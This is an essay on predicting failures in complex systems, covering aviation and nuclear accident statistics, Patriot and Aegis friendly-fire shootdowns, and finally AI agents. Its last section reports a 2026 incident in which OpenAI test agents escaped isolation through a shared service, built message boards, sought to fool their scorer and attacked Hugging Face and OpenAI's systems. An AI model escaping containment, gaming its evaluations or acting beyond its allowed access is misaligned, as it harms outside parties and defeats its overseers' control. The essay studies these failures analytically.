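Conditions can change while the system stays the same. Suppose an airliner has made a million flights without a certain failure, but only 300 of them through severe icing. The upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million for all flights, but 1 percent for flights in severe icing. A current example is false satellite navigation signals, which can mislead an aircraft about its position. IATA says reported cases rose 193 percent between 2023 and 2025. Years of safe navigation before that rise are weak evidence of how crews will cope with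 it.

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, as engineers often do when they add backups. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same run. If the program runs once a second and the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as one in 100.

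Testing might not show whether the versions fail independently. If they failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a century would probably not include a joint failure. Where failures are frequent enough to count, the evidence is against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than independent versions would have. The programmers had presumably found the same parts of the problem difficult.

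### Arguments from design

No aircraft undergoes 340,000 years of testing before approval, and engineers have reasons for confidence besides testing. They can calculate the load on a wing, break a few wings to check the calculation, and then trust the calculation for thousands more. They can also prove mathematically that a short program meets its specification.

Prior knowledge of this kind can make a small trial much more informative about flaws that often cause failures, but small trials are still nearly useless for finding flaws that rarely do. Suppose that good design work makes engineers 90 percent sure a device has no serious flaw, and that a flawed device would fail one time in 100. After 300 clean trials, the probability of a flaw drops from 10 percent to about half a percent. But if the flaw would cause a failure only once in a million trials, the same 300 trials leave the probability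 at almost 10 percent.

Redundancy can help too, if the backup is simple enough. In a 2012 paper, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby considered a complicated main system with a backup so simple that it might have no flaws. They showed that if the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and the backup has one chance in 1,000 of containing any flaw, both will fail together on at most about one demand in 10 million. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support the first number. The combined figure also depends on the second number, which is a judgment about how far to trust a proof that the backup has no flaws.

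Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system acts once a day and engineers can test each action in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. Some emergency shutdown systems might qualify, provided that the tests resemble real emergencies and someone can check the answers. For fast systems such as flight controls, Butler and Finelli conclude that the choice between methods has to rest on reasoning that no experiment can confirm.

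### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for half a century, long enough for the industry's record to provide a rough check on its estimates. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each event occurs and how often each safety system would fail to respond, and multiply these estimates. For example, if a station loses outside power once in 20 years and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100, it should lose all power once in 200,000 years.

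In 1975 a large US government study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Later assessments of individual plants have mostly fallen between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Designers of some new reactors claim a chance of less than one in a million.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five large commercial reactors have melted down in that time, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. The three at Fukushima had the same cause, so counting them as one accident is fairer for this purpose, which gives three accidents, or one per 6,700 reactor-years or so. Lists that include partial melts in small early reactors give a higher rate.

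With only three accidents, the 95 percent range for the true rate runs from about one accident in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000. This range includes the 1975 estimate but excludes an average of one in 100,000. If the average were that low, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be only about one in 900. The record therefore suggests that the world's reactors have been several times more dangerous than the more optimistic figures implied. It does not prove the assessments of American plants wrong, because nobody had made such an assessment for Chernobyl's design.

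Fukushima also exposed a weakness in the method, because a single event can disable several systems at once. An earthquake cut off the station's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. In the example above, a flood that disables everything once in 1,000 years would be 200 times as likely as the combination of separate failures. Analysts who overlook the flood will underestimate the risk by about that factor, even if they multiply the separate probabilities correctly.

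Statistical estimates from the same history differ widely as well. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi Core Meltdown Changed the Probability of Nuclear Accidents?*, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014) found that the accident should raise the estimated risk of a meltdown in the next year about tenfold. A simple average would have risen by only about half, but they rejected it because it treats a reactor-year in 1965 as equally relevant to one in 2010. They used a method that gives recent years more weight. A similar increase appears if each year counts 10 percent less than the one after it. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then have little effect on the average by 2010, and Fukushima raises it about ninefold. Giving recent years more weight makes the estimate reflect real changes in safety sooner, but it also exaggerates the effect of bad luck.

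In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, many without any core damage, and measured them by cost. Accidents costing over $20 million happened at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. They also estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. For a fleet of about 440 reactors, that is one in roughly 30,000 reactor-years. The first rate is about 75 times the second because it includes much smaller accidents.

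The costs are more worrying than the rates. In Wheatley and his colleagues' model of accidents since 1979, accidents that cost ten times as much are only about 3.5 times as rare, so the largest ones dominate the total cost. Fukushima alone accounted for 60 percent of the damage in their data. An average cost calculated before 2011 would have been far too low, and the next very large accident could make today's average look just as misleading. But the model's estimate of how rare the costliest accidents are depends on a handful of disasters, whose costs economists dispute.

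Since Fukushima, reactors have run for about another 6,000 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about one per 2,000 reactor-years, but this limit is higher than the historical average. The many improvements regulators required after 2011 may have worked very well, but the accident record cannot yet show it.

### Inevitable, frequent and acceptable

The accident records give rough rates for the accidents that Perrow called "inevitable" without saying how often they would happen. At today's traffic, IATA's figures imply about seven fatal airline accidents a year, so the chance of a year without one is about one in 1,000. A fatal accident is almost inevitable within a year or two, but someone who took one flight every day would wait about 15,000 years on average to be in one. For nuclear power, a rate of one core melt per 6,700 reactor-years means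 about one every 15 years worldwide, while a rate of one per 100,000 reactor-years would mean one every 230 years.

The size of accidents matters as well as their frequency. Airline accidents kill about 400 people in a bad year. An industry that killed nobody in most years but had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 400,000 people would average 400 deaths a year. But it would also have nearly a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe within a century, and a society might never recover from it.

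Checking the one in 1,000 figure would also be much harder. A century without an accident would only show that the yearly risk was probably below 3 percent, which is 30 times the claimed figure. Airlines found out how safe they were, and became safer, by investigating hundreds of crashes that were terrible but limited. An industry whose first accident would be unbearable has to rely on design arguments and near misses instead. Perrow's case for abandoning some technologies is therefore strongest where the worst accident is very large and nobody can check its rate in advance, however skilled the operators are.

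## Military air defence and ship control systems

Air defence crews cannot build up a record like that of airlines. A crew may wait years for a real attack and then face several in a week, from an enemy who wants the crew's weapons to fail. Crews can also make two opposite mistakes, letting a missile through or shooting down an aircraft they should have protected. American crews have made both mistakes with highly automated weapons.

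### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system defends troops against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve every launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

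In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a grenade attack at a nearby base had drawn other soldiers away to guard the perimeter, leaving a 22-year-old second lieutenant, just out of training, and two enlisted soldiers in the control trailer. The crew's outdated equipment could not connect to the network that carried other units' radar data. The lieutenant radioed the other units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars may not have been in a position to see it.

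The Tornado should have been transmitting "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio signal that identifies an aircraft as friendly. It was not, and nobody knows why. The battery could not have recognised the signal anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery was a capable unit that made about 45 percent of the war's successful interceptions of ballistic missiles.

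A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Army ordered crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby, unable to fire until someone switched them to ready. Crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to react.

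On 2 April, a Patriot unit on the road to Baghdad picked up a false track of an approaching ballistic missile. The track probably came from interference between Patriot radars, which the Army had strung out along the highway instead of spreading over an area. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, says the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two missiles launched immediately. They flew towards the false track, began searching with their own seekers, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. His IFF was working, and the Patriot's radar had correctly shown his jet as an aircraft.

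| Failure | Aircraft lost | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The computer classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Tornado | Testers had found the problem, but nobody had corrected it or included it in crew training |
| IFF did not identify the aircraft | Tornado | IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises |
| The radar showed a missile that did not exist | F/A-18 | Apparently nobody had foreseen it |
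| An order to prepare caused a launch | F/A-18 | The system worked as designed, but the officer did not have the setting in mind |

The loss of the Tornado resembles Three Mile Island because people in the organisation knew about the main failure modes but had not prepared the crew for them. The loss of the F/A-18 is closer to what Perrow described, because a new kind of false reading combined with a safety measure that was only about a week old. Standby was meant to give commanders a second look before any launch, but the same order could mean "prepare" or "fire" depending on the batteries' mode.

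Accounts differ on who was to blame. Scharre writes that the Army found nobody at fault in either case. Hawley says a board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order on 2 April, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight. Both accounts could be true if the Army did not act on the recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was obvious hindsight.

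### Two in eleven or three in twelve

Published accounts differ on the rate of these mistakes. Scharre counted two shootdowns in 11 engagements (18 percent) in his 2016 report and three friendly-fire incidents in 12 (25 percent) in his later book. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding repeats the higher figure in *Machine Failing* (2024). That figure includes the F-16 incident, which was friendly fire but did not involve a Patriot launch.

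Neither percentage is a good measure of the danger to pilots. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and all nine succeeded. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 percent, but pilots would have been no safer. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in this phase of the war, so Patriots shot down about one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many opportunities, even a very rare error is likely to occur.

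### Training and trust in the machine

The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to study what had gone wrong. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the shootdowns did not surprise him. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

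In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. The Army was confident in the system after the war, and then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the risks. A specialist who worked on the Army's inquiry told him years later that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003, but Hawley says researchers in his field can predict only the kinds of error people will make, not when or how often.

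Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley thinks supervisory control encourages it. A general described the crew's job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an undertrained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require a person to approve each shot.

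Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown. If the computer labels one friendly flight in 10,000 as an anti-radiation missile, and the enemy fires one such missile during 41,000 friendly flights, the crews will see about four false labels and one true one. They should therefore doubt each label, even though the computer is right about 99.99 percent of friendly flights. An expert who knew these figures would have good reason to hesitate, but would still need a way to check the label within a minute, and IFF, which existed for that purpose, was not working.

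Ding therefore doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much. This seems too pessimistic for the Tornado, because operators whose training had covered this error could at least have asked whether the object was an aircraft coming in to land. Ding's doubt is more convincing for the F/A-18, because the operators had no reason to expect a false ballistic missile.

Hawley recommends training with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the computer and when to question it. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added similar incidents to their training. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that soldiers left these jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of error still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Airline pilots had the same difficulty in simulators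 when familiar emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways.

### How Aegis crews set the rules

The US Navy's Aegis system connects a warship's radar to its weapons, and more than 80 ships carry it. Its crews can also let a computer fire, but they have much more influence over when it does. When Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia, its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained how crews write the computer's rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine".

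Months before a ship leaves port, its officers and senior sailors draft rules for the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. One rule might let the computer prepare a shot at an aircraft but require a person to fire. Another might let the computer fire at cruise missiles by itself. The crew can then activate one rule or a package of rules within seconds. Only the captain can authorise this, unless he or she has delegated the power in writing.

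When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the rules with the weapons locked. A key-operated switch cuts the electrical power needed to fire. The crew can then see which nearby ships and aircraft the system would have attacked under those rules, and check its predictions without endangering anyone. But the test takes place when there is no attack, and an enemy may later send something that did not appear in it.

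Galluch's sailors also demonstrated the system on simulated targets. Firing took under a minute by hand, less than half as long when the computer prepared the shot, and only a few seconds in fully automatic mode. Even then, an officer kept a hand on the key, unlocked the weapons for one shot and immediately locked them again. In a final run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight. Scharre concludes that the sailors respected the automation but did not trust it.

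He thinks the two systems embody different people's intentions. Patriot operators in 2003 chose among a few modes that designers had defined years earlier, whereas an Aegis captain decides what the computer will do on a particular voyage. The people in charge also differed in experience. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three Aegis ships, before he commanded one.

Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews keep their skills partly because they use the system every day at sea. Patriot crews spend most of their deployments watching screens that show little activity. The Army also judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have, so a commander who makes training harder may look worse. These are plausible reasons for the Navy to do better. But a demonstration by experienced sailors at a training centre shows the system at its best, and in 1988 an Aegis crew made a far worse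 mistake than either Patriot crew.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner followed its normal route, which led towards the ship, and its transponder identified it as a civilian aircraft. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and radioed several warnings, but received no answer. About four minutes after the airliner appeared on their radar, the captain ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people aboard died.

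The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a gun battle operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.

Another explanation is that crew members checked the wrong aircraft because Aegis had reassigned the airliner's track number. A Navy captain, Kristen Dotterway, reconstructed the sequence in a 1992 thesis. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The system may then have merged that track with another ship's track of the same aircraft, number 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Crew members who asked about 4474 would then have received the height of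 the Navy aircraft, which was descending. A third possibility is that someone read the airliner's shrinking distance as its height.

In each version the computer had the right data, but the crew could not tell what the aircraft was doing. The crew therefore failed the working test's condition that operators can observe the system's state, much like the crews at Halden whose indicator showed an open valve as closed. But the *Vincennes* crew also gave too little weight to the airliner's route and transponder signal, which were evidence against what it believed.

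Scharre argues that more automation might have helped, because a computer with well-written rules should not have fired at an aircraft on a civilian route with a civilian signal, and the gunfight would not have distracted it. This is reasonable, though nobody can replay the incident with different rules to test it. Computers can also misidentify aircraft without being distracted, as the Patriot's did with the Tornado.

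### Decisions made before the crew arrives

Ding traces many of these failures to how the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators first try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. The finished system may therefore have a confusing display, a fault that nobody found because nobody had asked how operators would use it, or a known fault that was too expensive to correct.

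His best evidence on the *Vincennes* comes from Matt Jaffe, who worked for RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had served on warships in Vietnam, and in the 1970s he urged his managers to have the display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but they refused. According to Jaffe, the Navy's review of the written requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. But the managers had reasonable objections. The screen had little space, more numbers could overload the operator, and the radar did not measure height precisely enough to make the calculation easy. A closer partnership with sailors might still have led to the same decision.

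#### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 a Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the area did not fire. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and because one-tenth has no exact binary form, each count introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error grew to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place.

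Technical specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction. Ding says they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A few days before the attack, the Army warned users that "very long" running times could cause errors, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

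A crew that knew how long the computer could safely run could have prevented this accident by restarting it every few hours. Expert knowledge of the failure mode would have been enough because the fault developed slowly and had a simple remedy. An organisation that was better at passing on warnings would have told the crew, which contradicts Ding's argument that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the accident.

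#### The John S. McCain, 2017

The USS *John S. McCain* had a touch-screen system for steering and engine control. Its commander had put the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards. On 21 August 2017, near Singapore, he ordered the crew to divide steering and engine control between two stations. Steering passed to the second station by mistake, and the sailor at the first reported that he had lost steering. Another sailor slowed only one of the two propellers, which helped turn the destroyer into the path of an oil tanker. The ships collided about three minutes after the first report, killing ten sailors.

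The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. Ding reports that operators often disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault messages because the display was hard to read. The Navy had its own specialists in designing equipment for people, but nobody consulted them when modernising the system. When the Navy asked its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

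The sailors were also badly short of sleep and lacked training on the system. According to Ding, the commander came to prefer backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. This workaround removed protections that the crew needed, although researchers studying high reliability organisations often praised experienced people for working around rules that no longer made sense.

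#### The Kabul airlift, 2021

Ding's example of a better approach is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force helped to fly out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. It planned the flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, which works in short cycles and tries each version with users. The evacuation required far more flights than the designers had expected, and the software began to fail intermittently. Engineers made several corrections within 12 hours. They rehearsed each one on a separate copy of the software, while liaison officers told them what planners needed.

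This program replaced software from a contract awarded in 2006. Ten years later, the developers of that older software still had little contact with users. The comparison supports Ding's argument, but a flight-planning tool is much easier to control than a missile battery. An error might have sent an aircraft off without a refuelling tanker, but planners could usually find it before take-off. The engineers had 12 hours in Kabul but would have had only one minute in the Patriot trailer. Ding doubts that software for controlling nuclear weapons should change so freely.

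#### How well the argument stands up

Ding tests his argument by asking what the two older theories miss. Perrow's theory fits the false missile track in 2003 well, because nobody expected the radars to interfere with one another, but it fits Dhahran and the Tornado poorly, because people already understood those failures. High reliability researchers would point to inexperienced Patriot operators, exhausted sailors on the *McCain*, and an officer on the *Vincennes* who reportedly used his screen to hold sticky notes. Better crews would have helped in each case, but they would still have had the same displays and controls.

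The cases are good evidence that design decisions limited what operators could do. In control theory terms, designers choose what operators can measure and which inputs they have, and training changes neither. The cases are weaker evidence that the waterfall model caused the accidents, because nearly all major American weapons of that period went through a similar process, including those without a famous accident. Aegis kept much of its original design after 1988, yet its crews went decades without another known shootdown like the one by the *Vincennes*. Ding also chose three accidents and one success, so his study can show how bad software contributes to accidents but not how much accident rates would fall if the Pentagon bought software differently.

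### What an enemy adds

Unlike the staff of a nuclear power station, an air defence crew faces people who are trying to make its system fail. Scharre lists several ways this makes accidents more likely, including false signals, missing information and less time.

An enemy can look for the mistakes a system makes and cause them deliberately. Suppose a computer correctly classifies 99 percent of the ways a missile could approach. If missiles came at random, it would misclassify one in 100, but an enemy who discovers the exception can send every missile that way. Consistent behaviour, which users value in peacetime because they can learn it, therefore also helps an enemy in war.

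The presence of an enemy also makes people on the same side harder to identify. The Tornado may have been silent because its crew turned off the IFF over Iraq, so that the signal would not give them away, and forgot to turn it back on. The Soviet Union could have telephoned Washington during the 1983 false alarm, but it would have had little reason to believe the answer.

Time may be the most serious problem. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second might first appear on a ship's radar about 25 kilometres away, which leaves 83 seconds. If firing by hand takes 50 seconds, the crew can deal with one missile. If four arrive together, handling them one at a time takes 200 seconds. Galluch said that manual control works well against one or two threats, but that ten or twelve people can miss something when many arrive at once. Even cautious navies therefore want an automatic mode.

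Holding fire until everyone is certain can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Let $p$ be the probability that an approaching object is a missile that would kill $L_s$ people on the ship, and let $L_a$ be the number who would die if the crew shot at an innocent aircraft. Counting only lives, the crew should fire if

$$p > \frac{L_a}{L_a + L_s}$$

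With 37 lives at risk on the ship and two in a friendly jet, the crew should fire if the probability of an attack is above 5 percent. If the aircraft could be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to 89 percent. This crude calculation leaves out the rules of engagement and the value of the ship, but it shows why a crew has to know what else might be in the sky as well as what a missile looks like.

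High speed can cause trouble between automated systems even when no weapons are fired. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 10 percent within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading after such a fall, and regulators have since strengthened the rules for doing so. Scharre points out that nobody can halt a war in the same way, so each side must build its own way to stop its weapons.

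### What official inquiries leave out

Investigations of these accidents usually concentrate on the crew. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* refers to the captain more than 70 times, but Ding found that it never mentions RCA. An expert on military accidents told him that serving officers staff most inquiries and prefer not to implicate the senior people who buy equipment. Ding looked further back, but he relied partly on interviews with engineers and specialists held decades later, when they knew which of their warnings had come true. He also relied heavily on Hawley for the Patriot, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

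The public record consists of a few American cases. Ding chose them partly because he could interview the people involved and find the documents. Other countries operate similar weapons, and some probably publish less when something goes wrong. Parts of the American record are also secret, including a fuller version of a 1988 audit that criticised Aegis testing. The audit found that crews could often guess when and from where a test target would appear.

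Successes are even harder to find, because there is often no inquiry when a crew suspects a false track and holds its fire. Nobody outside the armed forces can therefore calculate how often experts correct the system's errors.

### The Gettysburg and the limits of safe use

Many people who know these weapons well think experts can use them safely within set limits. Despite his criticisms, Hawley supports automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, provided crews accept that the system can be wrong and have gained real expertise through hands-on training. Scharre wrote in 2018 that no Aegis ship had repeated the *Vincennes* accident in nearly thirty years, and credited crews that set the rules, watched the system and kept a hand on the key.

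On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the ship carried the latest version of the Aegis system. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the cruiser fired at two jets within about a minute. The first missile hit, and the jet's two crew members ejected. The second missed. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Business Insider says the cruiser's crew mistook the first two jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area.

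The Navy published its findings a year later in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Investigators blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. They also found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. In the 1980s, researchers had admired aircraft carrier crews for the habits that were missing here. The published summary does not mention Aegis, so readers cannot judge from it how much the displays or the software contributed.

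The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that naval officials repeatedly called this shootdown and three other accidents on the same deployment preventable, despite months of missile and drone attacks. If better training and teamwork would have prevented the shootdown, experts could still keep such a weapon within safe limits.

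The pessimists reply that war wears those limits down. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the shootdown came seven days after the group entered the Red Sea and hours after its first strike on Yemen. The Houthis had responded earlier than the crew expected. John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations' disarmament institute, told Scharre that weapons with more autonomy would fail in ways nobody had anticipated. Hawley expects mistakes like those of 2003 to remain possible as long as machines need people to step in when they fail and people remain bad at doing so at short notice. Scharre concludes that good procedures can make accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them.

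Scharre takes this as a reason to keep people involved. After the Tornado was lost, people could halt the Patriots and change how they worked. Otherwise, the same misclassification could have destroyed more aircraft. Thousands of copies of one program might also make an identical mistake on the same day, which thousands of soldiers are unlikely to do. But human intervention may offer little protection over a very short period. The crew of the *Gettysburg* fired their second missile before anyone had recognised the first mistake.

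The long gap between the 1988 and 2024 shootdowns is weaker evidence for the optimists than it looks. Galluch told Scharre that he could sail for months without activating any automatic rules. Such voyages give a crew practice, but they hardly test whether it can tell friend from enemy under missile attack. A fair accident rate would be based only on the hours that Aegis ships spent under attack with friendly or civilian aircraft nearby, and no public source gives that number. Both known shootdowns happened within hours of the crew's own side opening fire.

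## Incident reports on AI systems run by their developers

Patriot and Aegis crews work with software that other people designed years earlier, whereas companies that develop advanced AI systems often run their own models. The staff who test a model can talk to the people who trained it, change its environment or switch it off, and some have published research on how such models fail. If knowing how a system fails were enough to control it like a tool, these operators should be able to do so.

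Developers' knowledge has a gap that Fermi's did not. They choose the text a language model learns from and the tasks that earn it a reward, and training then adjusts billions of numbers whose joint effect nobody can work out on paper. Developers therefore know much more about how they made a model than about what it will do in a situation they have not tested.

### Tool AI and agent AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who assumed that an advanced AI would have to act in the world by itself. He gave the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky called this tool AI, as distinct from an agent AI, which would also drive the car. He thought that even a very capable system could work as a tool, with a person deciding whether to act on its results.

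The engineer Eric Drexler similarly proposed in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that many separate services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, could do the work people expected from a single agent with broad goals. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that such restraint would not last. An agent does not have to wait for a person, and it can learn faster by choosing what to try next, so users have good reasons to turn their tools into agents.

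Developers have since done much of what Branwen expected. The same language model is a tool when it answers a question and an agent when software lets it run commands, read the results and keep working for hours. Whether a model is a tool or an agent in Karnofsky's sense depends on both the model and how people set it up.

Complexity makes a system's behaviour hard to foresee, whether or not the system has a goal. An agent can also be hard to control because its pursuit of a goal can defeat a correction that would otherwise have worked. Here, a system pursues a goal if it tries other routes to the same result when someone blocks the first, whether or not it wants anything. By contrast, when technicians close off a faulty pipe in a chemical plant, the plant does not try to reroute the flow through another.

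### Reproducible answers and predictable ones

Language models often don't meet a basic requirement for a tool, which is to give the same result when used the same way. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and operators usually have it pick at random according to those probabilities. They can turn off the randomness so that it always picks the most likely one, but the answers may still vary.

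In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, explained why a language model's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101. Servers process several users' requests together to save time, and the software changes the order of its additions depending on how many requests it is handling.

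The team gave one model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 words or pieces of words. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team rewrote the software so that the number of requests no longer affected the order in which it added numbers, all 1,000 answers were identical. In one speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

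Engineers can therefore make a model reproducible, with some trade-offs, but that does not make it predictable. The software that protects passwords, for example, turns a given password into the same string every time, but nobody can predict that string without running the software. An operator could run a copy of the model first to see its answer. That works for a single question but much less well for an agent, whose next input depends on what a website or another agent sends back.

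### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, staff had switched off the safeguards used in customer versions and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in its own environment, with no direct route to the internet or to other agents, but all the agents could fetch software packages from one shared internal service.

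Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another through the shared service and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained for persistence, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

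Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents started looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. It did not, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out by forbidden means. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI emphasizes that they were looking for solutions.

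OpenAI's staff had several chances to recognise the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people at OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left the first message on the shared service | No response |
| 26 May | Several reached the internet through the service | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | They probed the internal network | Responders traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
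| 4–6 July | They overloaded the service, which they already controlled | Responders took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about |
| 7–8 July | They found a new route to the internet and built a new message board | Staff had just restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI connected the intrusion with its agents |
| 19–20 July | They attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led responders to stop the test and discover the link |

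The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI more mildly concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But an outsider can't judge the decision of 27 June without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

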